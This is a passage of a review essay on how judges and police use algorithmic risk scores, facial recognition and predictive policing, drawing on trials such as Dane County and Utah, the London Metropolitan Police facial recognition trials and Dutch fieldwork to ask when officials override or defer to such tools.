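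Cross-checking is an important addition because the officers in the experiment had to pick a place on the spot. In the invented table above, suppose the officer checks every case in which the tool disagrees, and the check always finds the right answer. The officer now gets 94 decisions right instead of 70 if the officer's and the tool's mistakes are unrelated, but 85 if they overlap. In the other 15 cases, both are wrong and agree, so the officer doesn't check. A police force would have to check some of the cases in which officers and tools agree to estimate how often both are wrong.

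Checking also takes time, so the same rule can't suit every task. An officer chasing a car can't investigate 38 disagreements in every 100 decisions, while a detective with a face match may have days to look for other evidence before making an arrest.

Organisations have to make such checks possible. Selten and colleagues concluded from their experiment that police forces cannot rely on individual officers alone to judge a system's quality, and need institutional safeguards. Mehrotra and colleagues want public bodies to assess tools by the quality of the resulting decisions instead of by how much users trust them, and to leave officers free to depart from the advice. They also suggest exploring evaluative AI, in which a system helps users test their own hypotheses with evidence for and against them. Officers would then have no recommendation to accept or reject, but they could still pay attention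 only to evidence for the side they favour.

Any help given to officers must be usable in their work. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* studied Dutch police employees who use software that sorts texts into categories. These employees considered usability and usefulness very important. The paper also warns that users often misunderstand explanations that are too technical or abstract.

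## Risk scores in real courtrooms

American courts have let researchers study risk scores on real defendants, which avoids the main weakness of experiments with imaginary suspects. The judges are deciding whether a real person goes free, and researchers can later check whether released defendants came back to court.

Anyone can look up how the Public Safety Assessment works, which makes it a useful test of openness. By contrast, the secrecy of COMPAS was one reason Wisconsin's highest court required written cautions to judges. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the Public Safety Assessment's development, and dozens of jurisdictions give it to judges who decide on release soon after an arrest. It uses age and eight factors about criminal history to produce three scores. Two are for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The third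 is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way, but each writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, based on its resources and how much risk it will accept. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the value of each factor, the past events behind those values, and the recommendation, which the judge may ignore. A judge who suspects a mistake in the record can therefore trace it, as Garrett and Rudin would want.

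### Randomly withholding the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such a tool on real bail decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court employee numbered cases as they arrived and staff gave the judge the tool's printout for even-numbered cases only. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because they did not know which number came next. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

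The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge required cash bail from 25.2 percent of defendants when deciding without the printout and 25.6 percent when deciding with it.

These totals are nearly identical because two opposite shifts in the judge's decisions roughly cancelled out. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it 43 percent of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash bail 15 percent of the time without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent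 after seeing it.

Overall, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent of cases where the judge had. In most of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it, the judge would therefore have made the same decision anyway, so most of that agreement was not reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but that is the rate of agreement for cases where the judge had not seen them.

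### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows how defendants who were required to post bail would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of it with the random assignment. Since chance decided which cases came with a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, although nobody knows what that share is. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be requiring cash bail from fewer of them:

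mistaken bail decisions = people who would behave well − people released who did behave well

The unknown number is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. They can then estimate whether the printout changes how many mistakes the judge makes, but not the total. The method works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, because knowing might affect how they behave.

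The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how the calculation works.

| Outcome | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The rate of mistaken releases was 1.1 percentage points lower with the printout. The share of people who got a signature bond and behaved well was 0.7 points higher, so the rate of mistaken bail decisions must have been about 0.7 points lower. Together, mistakes were a little under 2 points lower. Chance could easily explain this difference, since a simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to about 6 points more. The same calculation for missed court dates gives about 1 point more mistakes with the printout.

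Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. Few decisions changed, so a large improvement was unlikely. But a trial of this size could easily miss a reduction of 3 mistakes in every 100 decisions, which would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that applying the recommendations automatically would have produced significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

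That comparison may reflect how strict the recommendations were more than how well the scores rank people. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, while the judge required it for 25 percent. Only about 6 percent of defendants went on to commit a new violent crime, so if both types of mistake count equally, almost every additional demand for cash bail adds a mistake, and a judge who released everyone would score very well.

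### The same tool with stricter judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges there made their decisions online from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal record they found if they chose to search. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, they also saw the assessment.

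The table compares the two trials, with percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

| | Dane County, without | Dane County, with | Utah, without | Utah, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool advised against release on a promise alone | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| The judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| The judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

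The tool's recommendations were about equally strict in both places, but the judges differed in strictness. Agreement between the judges and the tool rose by about six points in each trial. Judges in Utah were far harsher than the tool, so greater agreement there meant more releases. Among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, they released 20 percent without the assessment and 28 percent with it. Even with the assessment, they required cash bail from most of these defendants.

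The assessment led judges to spare about 5 more defendants in 100 from cash bail. Within two years, about 17 percent of all defendants in the group with the assessment had a new arrest or citation for a jailable offence, compared with 16 percent in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain.

Whether this counts as better judging depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Imai and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, varying how much harm they assigned to bail and to crime. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the assessment. A court that adopts a tool to improve decisions has to decide how to weigh these harms before anyone can tell whether the tool worked.

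Imai and colleagues also identify a limit of risk scores that would remain even if judges fully understood them. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge needs to know how bail would change that. Suppose two defendants have identical scores, each with a 30 percent chance of committing a crime if released on a promise. Cash bail might prevent the first from offending but have no effect on the second, or even make the second more likely to offend.

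Judges in both trials received scores from a tool that was simple, published and fully itemised on the page, yet they still disagreed with it in a quarter of cases in one place and half in the other. Neither trial tests openness directly, since no judge received a secret version of the same score.

### Whose overrides beat the algorithm

Frequent overrides would be welcome if judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they do, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had developed its own tool, which, like the Public Safety Assessment, gives two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. All the judges were trained in the scoring system, and each report listed the factors behind the scores. The judges overrode 12 percent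 of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a tool because they disagree with it about who is dangerous or because they have a different tolerance for risk. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 percent who had the lowest scores. A judge who was stricter than the tool but ranked defendants in the same order would perform the same as the algorithm on this test.

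The researchers still had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They relied on the court's rota, which in effect assigned defendants to judges at random within each shift. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their cases show roughly how often that whole group misbehaves when released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the rate of misbehavior if everyone had been released.

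An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

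This need not contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge outperformed the tool, because the two studies differed in tool, place and question. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County had set them, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and compared only the choice of whom to release. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse advice if the people who turn its scores into recommendations set the wrong cutoffs.

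The more skilled judges were not noticeably more experienced than the less skilled ones, and the two groups did not differ in politics or legal training, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more skilled. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and the defendants in those cases were similar on the recorded factors.

The skilled judges stood out because they used information the algorithm did not have, such as a description of the alleged offence or a note about mental illness. To show this, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded factors alone. The skilled judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The less skilled judges did worse, and would have improved by deciding as the model predicted.

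The judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for serious violence. In a survey, the less skilled judges attached far more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the skilled ones attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

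These findings don't fit easily with a simple version of the claim that officials must understand a tool to weigh its outputs. All the judges had training in the scoring, yet most still made poor overrides. The successful minority seem to have known which facts about a defendant, beyond those the tool used, were worth acting on. They may also have understood the tool better, but the court records show only what judges decided, not what they thought a score of 4 meant.

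### When judges want something else

The bail judges in that city had one legal aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment a person deserves, so a judge who departs from a risk score has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment, the form whose users Garrett and Monahan surveyed. The form recommends an alternative to jail or prison for defendants who score below a cutoff. Defendants just below and just above the cutoff are nearly identical, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, fewer than half of all defendants recommended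 for an alternative sentence received one.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the state introduced the form in 2002. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. Total incarceration did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age is much of the explanation. Young adults reoffend more than older ones, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. A judge can know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the defendant's youth justifies a lighter sentence.

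In their published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise conclude that judges departed from the tool's recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other aims. The article also finds that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the tool, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences. On this evidence, the judges' apparent misuse of the tool was partly disagreement with its purpose.

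Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew after it was introduced, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. The researchers detected no statewide increase in disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate one.

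Over time, judges seem to have used the form less. It gave them little more than a ticked box on the cover sheet. The score was on a later page, with no estimate of the chance of reoffending. Some of the departures also had nothing to do with a judge's opinion of the score. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, in which prosecutors often negotiated the sentence, and many judges in Garrett and Monahan's survey had few alternatives to prison.

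### A recommendation as protection from blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges set initial bail by telephone. A court official described the arrest and could mention whether a simple points-based tool rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The state did not change how it calculated the risk levels.

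With the recommendation, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, measured against the trend for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Judges could already learn the risk level, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them about risk.

Part of this rise may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required officials to mention them in every case. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone had an effect of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. That is a large effect for advice that a judge could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the official on the phone.

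Albright attributes this to judges' concern about blame. Releasing someone looks like a mistake if that person then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained person would have behaved well. A recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share responsibility when a released person commits a crime.

A simplified version of Albright's model, with invented numbers, shows how a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. A judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame if it happened. The expected blame for release is therefore 2 units. If the expected blame for requiring money bail is 1.5 units, the judge requires it. A recommendation to release reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 6, so the expected blame for release falls to 1.2 units,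 and the judge releases the defendant.

The judge in this example relies on the recommendation without needing to understand anything about the tool. A bad recommendation from the same legislature would offer the same protection. This kind of reliance can also lead to harsher decisions. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant out on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment. A judge who remembers such cases may follow a high score despite privately doubting it.

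The same effect may have occurred in Virginia. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have protected judges from political blame for leniency. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

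Albright's data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature, whether or not they feared blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by McLaughlin and Spiess, offers a more general model in which people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, for whatever reason. The recommendation may even have been informative, since Kentucky's judges heard the word "moderate" without a probability and could have inferred from the new law that moderate risk was lower than they had assumed.

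Albright partly addresses this last possibility. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges did not need the new law to know that these defendants were low risk.

### Which causes the data can separate

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers still poorly understand why judges override them. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the tools were associated with small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Kentucky's result looks larger, perhaps because its law carried the legislature's authority and called for far more leniency than judges had been showing. Ninety percent of defendants were low or moderate risk, but only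 32 percent of all defendants had avoided money bail before the law.

The review also finds no sign that judges rely on tools too much. High override rates do not rule out overreliance, because a judge who rejects good advice in one case may follow bad advice in the next. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such a judge could rely on the tool about the right amount but in the wrong cases.

Researchers have isolated private information better than any other cause of overrides, because its effect can be measured in the results. If judges override a tool because they have useful information that it lacks, the people they release should misbehave less than those the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues found this pattern for a tenth of the judges they studied and the reverse for the rest.

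The researchers also tested whether the other judges had different aims, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities.

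Virginia's data do not clearly show whether judges were lenient towards young defendants out of mercy or because they underestimated how often young people reoffend, since both would have produced the same sentences. Mercy is the more likely explanation because leniency towards the young fits a long legal tradition.

Fear of blame is hard to distinguish from poor judgment. The less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after another judge's defendant committed a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that the judges could equally be protecting themselves, if such a crime makes the public watch lenient judges more closely. Either way, more low-risk people stay in jail, but better information about risk would help only if the judges were mistaken about the risk.

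None of these comparisons isolates the effect of misunderstanding the score, the cause most relevant to the claim that users need to understand their tools. The two trials varied whether judges received a package of scores, criminal history and advice, while Kentucky's law varied the advice. A trial could test understanding by giving every judge the score and recommendation, and also telling a random half of them what percentage of local defendants with that score went on to miss court or commit a crime. The percentages should lead to better overrides if judges were misreading the scores, but make little difference if they were protecting themselves or pursuing other aims.

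## Fieldwork with police and public officials

Court records can't show how officials understand their tools, so researchers have also interviewed officials and watched them work.

*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports interviews with 27 people who were building or running machine learning systems for public bodies in five countries. The systems helped officials decide, for instance, which tax returns to examine or where to send patrols. Most of the interviewees designed models or managed projects, so Veale learned more about what developers think users need than about what users think.

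### Simple models and withheld reasons

Some of these developers had chosen simpler models to win their colleagues' acceptance. Staff at two tax agencies could build neural networks but often preferred methods that were easier to explain, such as logistic regression, which estimates a probability by adding up weighted factors. The head of analytics at one agency reported "better buy-in" from colleagues who could see a model's logic. This supports the claim that openness makes operators more confident, although the evidence comes from people who wanted the models accepted, not from the colleagues themselves.

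A contractor who built a risk score for gang members and knife crime cut the number of variables from 18,000 to 8. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of about 75 percent, and the contractor thought this avoided a trade-off between accuracy and openness. But the target may only have hidden the trade-off. For example, if a model with 200 variables would have been right 80 percent of the time, the police gave up about five points of accuracy without knowing it.

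The other tax agency also preferred models it could explain, but it kept part of the explanation from its own auditors. It told them what the model was designed to find, such as businesses that would go bankrupt within six months, and which kinds of business it covered. It withheld the indicators that had raised a particular business's risk score, because its head of analytics feared that auditors would base their investigations on them. Suppose that filing late raises a business's score. An auditor who knows this might examine the late filings and overlook a hidden bank account, or start pursuing late filers whom the model rates as low risk. The auditors' findings also become data for the next model, which could then give late filing too much weight.

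Veale calls this kind of behaviour internal gaming. It is a reason not to give users a full understanding of a tool, especially users who investigate. An auditor who doesn't know why the model chose a business provides a more independent check on the model. A judge has no investigation to keep independent, and needs the reasons for a score to catch errors in the record. Even with auditors, the agency could reveal the indicators after they finished investigating. The same head of analytics valued transparency when the agency had to explain a decision to a taxpayer or a tribunal.

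The danger may also be smaller than the agency feared, since most of the worries about gaming that Veale heard were hypothetical.

No public body seemed to keep a reliable list of such projects, so Veale found them through news reports, freedom of information requests and personal introductions. People who agree to discuss their work may be unusually thoughtful about it. His interviews therefore show that some agencies simplify models or withhold reasons, but not how many do. He suggests that practice varies at least as much as the interviews show.

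### How London officers treated alerts

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) studied officers using live facial recognition on six days between June 2018 and February 2019. When the software found a possible match, officers in a van compared the two faces. If they thought the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity. The table shows what happened after the 42 alerts the researchers could analyse.

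| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped someone who was not the person on the list | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. The headline figure counts the 20 unchecked alerts as wrong. Many of them probably were, since some of the rejected matches paired people of different sexes or ethnicities. But the only firm figure is that the software correctly identified 8 of the 22 people stopped, or 36 percent.

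In a later chapter, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray conclude that officers had a "presumption to intervene" and showed "deference to the algorithm". Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely right than wrong, so well over half of the stops should have found the right person. The numbers alone are weak evidence of deference, because officers who were right half the time would do this badly in about one in seven such trials. But the officers also accepted the first seven alerts, only one of which was right.

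Officers heard at every briefing that an alert was never enough to establish someone's identity, but at one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

Much of the deference came from time pressure and had little to do with what officers understood. Officers who stood close to the cameras had only seconds to act before the person walked past, while those further away had more time to think but were more likely to lose the person. In Leicester Square, an officer's radio and tablet failed, so he left the van and ran after someone himself. A later comparison of the two photographs showed that only one face had moles and that the eyes were different colours. The officer needed more time to look at the photographs, which a better grasp of error rates would not have given him.

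On the last day, officers on the street used handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the van and also showed matches below the van's threshold. At least five times, officers with these devices decided to stop someone, often while their colleagues in the van were still deliberating. In one of these stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The team in the van later judged the match not credible. Two of these five stops found the right person, compared with six of the other 17, so there is no clear sign that deliberation in the van made stops more accurate.

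### When following the software made sense

Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, compare London with trials in South Wales. The software gave each match a similarity score between 0 and 1, and in London it raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Trainers in South Wales told officers to ignore the scores and look at the faces, but officers often read high scores aloud. In London, officers sometimes relied on a high score to decide whether to stop someone.

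The London logs suggest that the scores deserved attention, even though relying on them looks like more deference. The logs include scores for 17 of the 22 stops. All six stops with a score of 0.61 or higher found the right person, compared with two of the 11 with lower scores. The sample is tiny, and the 0.61 dividing line was chosen after seeing the results, so it would be rash to base a rule on it. But officers were missing this kind of comparison. They could see the scores, but nobody had told them how often matches with each score turned out to be right.

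Officers in South Wales were more sceptical. At the Champions League final in Cardiff, where the police had loaded many poor-quality photographs, the software raised 2,632 alerts over four days and officers accepted 3 percent of them. Across the other Welsh deployments they accepted 80 of 268, or 30 percent, while London officers accepted 62 percent. These figures show that police don't always defer to facial recognition software. They don't prove that the Welsh officers judged better, because the alerts may have been worse.

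An officer's own experience could also be a poor guide. One Welsh officer lost trust in the system after seeing few correct alerts in his van, although colleagues elsewhere in the city made several arrests with it that day. A record of results from all the vans would have corrected his impression. Another officer, used to ordinary security cameras, zoomed out to see more of the street, which gave the software too much to process, and it stopped detecting faces. That mistake does support teaching users how a tool works.

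### Deployments since the trials

Live facial recognition now seems to make far fewer mistakes. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that between September 2024 and September 2025, London police made 962 arrests after using it and counted ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, which is a reason to examine error rates by group, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely.

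Other forces report similar accuracy. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) covers five deployments in the city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, in which cameras scanned about 114,000 faces. The police confirmed 52 of the 55 alerts as correct and classed the other three as correct but unconfirmed. Making the same distinction in London's trials would have prevented much of the argument over them. Only 14 of the 55 alerts led to an arrest.

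These improvements change when officers should rely on the software. Being ready to stop anyone it flagged was a mistake when most stops found the wrong person, but is usually right if almost every alert is correct. Officers could therefore have become better at relying on the tool without understanding it any better. They might also become less alert to its rare errors. The new figures come from police forces and don't cover how officers weigh alerts, which Fussey and Murray could observe.

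Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a system is useful. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. By contrast, the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, that led to more than 170 arrests. Recorded crime there fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

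Misunderstanding is a clearer problem in retrospective facial recognition, where investigators search a database for a face from existing footage. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian article on a report by the official police inspectorate. Inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence (a lead to follow up) rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Others uploaded blurred photographs or pictures with several faces.

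This is some of the best direct evidence that users need to understand a tool. Investigators usually have more time than an officer watching someone disappear into a crowd, so haste is a less likely explanation for their mistakes. A short explanation of what a match means and which photographs work could prevent many of these mistakes. But the inspectors' findings, as Bot Mutiny reports them, don't show how common the mistakes were.

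### Resistance and pressure

For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court. In both places, supporters of predictive tools described them as more objective and efficient than human judgment, but staff resisted the tools, ignored them or worked around them. Police and judges differ greatly in training and independence, so the similarity suggests that resistance depends partly on how a tool affects people's work. An official may fully understand a prediction and still resent it as a judgment on their skill.

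Veale heard a similar story from a former head of a national predictive policing programme. Helicopter pilots disliked directions from a system because they were used to choosing their own route. Police motorcyclists were happy to follow them, since the system sent them from one likely crime to the next and they had joined the police to catch criminals. The head of a different project tried to prevent resentment by letting officers choose among the top predictions. This may increase use of the system, but it also makes it easier to pick whichever prediction matches their suspicions.

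Organisations can instead push officers to follow a tool. *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, 2021) compares predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam. The paper calls the Berlin arrangement an "algorithmic cage" because it strengthened control from above, and the Amsterdam one an "algorithmic colleague" because it left room for professional judgment.

*L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, Université Laval's French-language summary of the study, describes the Berlin and Amsterdam systems in more detail. Each day, Berlin's system, KrimPro, scored the burglary risk of squares 400 metres wide, and local police received coloured maps of the results. Local staff had no training in the system and saw it as a black box, yet they felt strong pressure to follow it. In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists used the Crime Anticipation System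 (CAS) to prepare weekly reports and daily briefings, adding their own knowledge to its predictions. Managers wanted staff to use the system but did not check whether they did.

The Berlin case shows that officers can rely on a system without trusting or understanding it. If they follow a map because their superiors expect it, explaining the map may give them better reasons to disagree with it, but they may still not be allowed to act on those reasons.

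Meijer and colleagues attribute the contrast to each organisation's norms, not to the technology. That is plausible, but a comparison of two cities can't establish it. The tools also differed in ways that could affect officers' freedom, since Amsterdam's specialists could choose which crimes to display while Berlin's local police received a finished map. The study relied on interviews and policy documents, so it can't show which arrangement led to better patrols.

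### Understanding held by a team

Amsterdam's approach seems to rely on specialists to understand the tool and interpret it for everyone else. One of Veale's interviewees described how such specialists helped on a predictive policing project. Intelligence officers used to draw patrol maps themselves, but now added notes to the software's maps. They might know that a building with many past burglaries had new locks, or that police had identified the person behind a series of break-ins. A patrol officer could then make good use of the map without knowing how the software worked.

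The specialists can also hide how much of the result is their own work. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018) followed the use of CAS, which predicted crime in squares 125 metres wide and blocks of four hours, in a large Dutch city for 23 months, including 410 hours of observation. Intelligence officers often found its output confusing. It sometimes covered whole districts in high-risk squares, or predicted car burglaries where cars were not allowed. The intelligence officers reduced this output to one tidy slide for the police officers' briefing.

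Intelligence officers did not always choose locations by risk. Two of them once picked two new trouble spots over the usual ones because patrol officers might get bored of seeing the same places. Intelligence officers also added possible suspects from other databases, which made it look as if CAS had considered those suspects. When officers at a briefing objected that one suspect was a much more serious criminal than the predicted nuisance suggested, their commander replied that the intelligence department must have had a reason.

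Patrol officers came to regard this advice as more objective than their own judgment. They trusted it as a machine's output, but it was partly a colleague's guess about what would interest them. One officer had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that "that machine must really be a monster". The system's complexity made it more impressive to officers, contrary to the claim about openness and confidence. Their trust was unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test, because CAS would have seemed just as complex if its predictions had been worthless.

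CAS used logistic regression, which the tax agencies Veale studied chose because it was easier to explain. Yet the intelligence officers complained that they couldn't tell which of its 50 or so variables mattered most. A model that is easier to explain doesn't help users if nobody shows them how it works.

The fieldwork also complicates Amsterdam's "algorithmic colleague", because patrol officers may have little reason to use their own judgment even when the system leaves intelligence specialists free to use theirs. Waardenburg and colleagues studied one city, and other stations may have divided these roles differently. But an organisation that relies on specialists needs to tell patrol officers which parts of a briefing come from the software and which from a person.

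A police force also needs to decide who answers for mistakes. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) found that data professionals in the Dutch police made consequential choices and were aware of public values, but often distanced themselves from responsibility. If patrol officers defer to the data staff and the data staff see the decision as someone else's, nobody may feel obliged to question a prediction.

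Users sometimes need knowledge that isn't in the software to interpret its output. A police modeller told Veale about a system for predicting human trafficking, of which the force had very few reports. After a tip, an intelligence officer had investigated car washes and found cases. The model then predicted trafficking almost entirely at car washes. A user could learn from the model's formula that car washes raised the predicted risk, but would need to know about the tip to realise that the police had hardly looked anywhere else.

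Such knowledge is easily lost when a force copies software from elsewhere. A developer on the project with annotated maps told Veale that other police districts received the same software but had to build their own process for turning its predictions into patrols. Some gave the job of checking the maps to people who were not quite qualified for it. Tax officials raised similar concerns about large suppliers that sell models from one agency to another. A trial at the original site tests the software and its interpreters together, so a district that adopts only the software can't assume it will get the same results.

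## Documented failures in policing and courts

Lawsuits and official inquiries often reconstruct a decision in more detail than a researcher watching daily work can, but they cover only decisions that went badly enough for someone to complain. If a detective checks a wrong face match and drops it, no court hears about it. Case reports can therefore show how errors happen but not how often they do. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen recent American wrongful arrests linked to the technology. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many searches the police ran, and it leaves out any innocent people who pleaded guilty or never learned that software had identified them.

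### Arrests after a face match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The police had two blurry surveillance photographs of the theft, and facial recognition software had wrongly linked Williams to it. He spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention centre and slept on a cement floor, according to Metro Times. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the remark that the police "thought this was some type of magic".

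According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams alleged in his lawsuit that a detective had misled the judge who issued the arrest warrant by leaving facts out of the application. He also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained officers in its dangers. Knowing how often the software fails on blurry pictures would have given the detective a reason to look for other evidence, while knowing how it compares faces would probably not have helped much. Detroit also had no rule requiring other evidence, which would have worked whatever the detective believed about the software.

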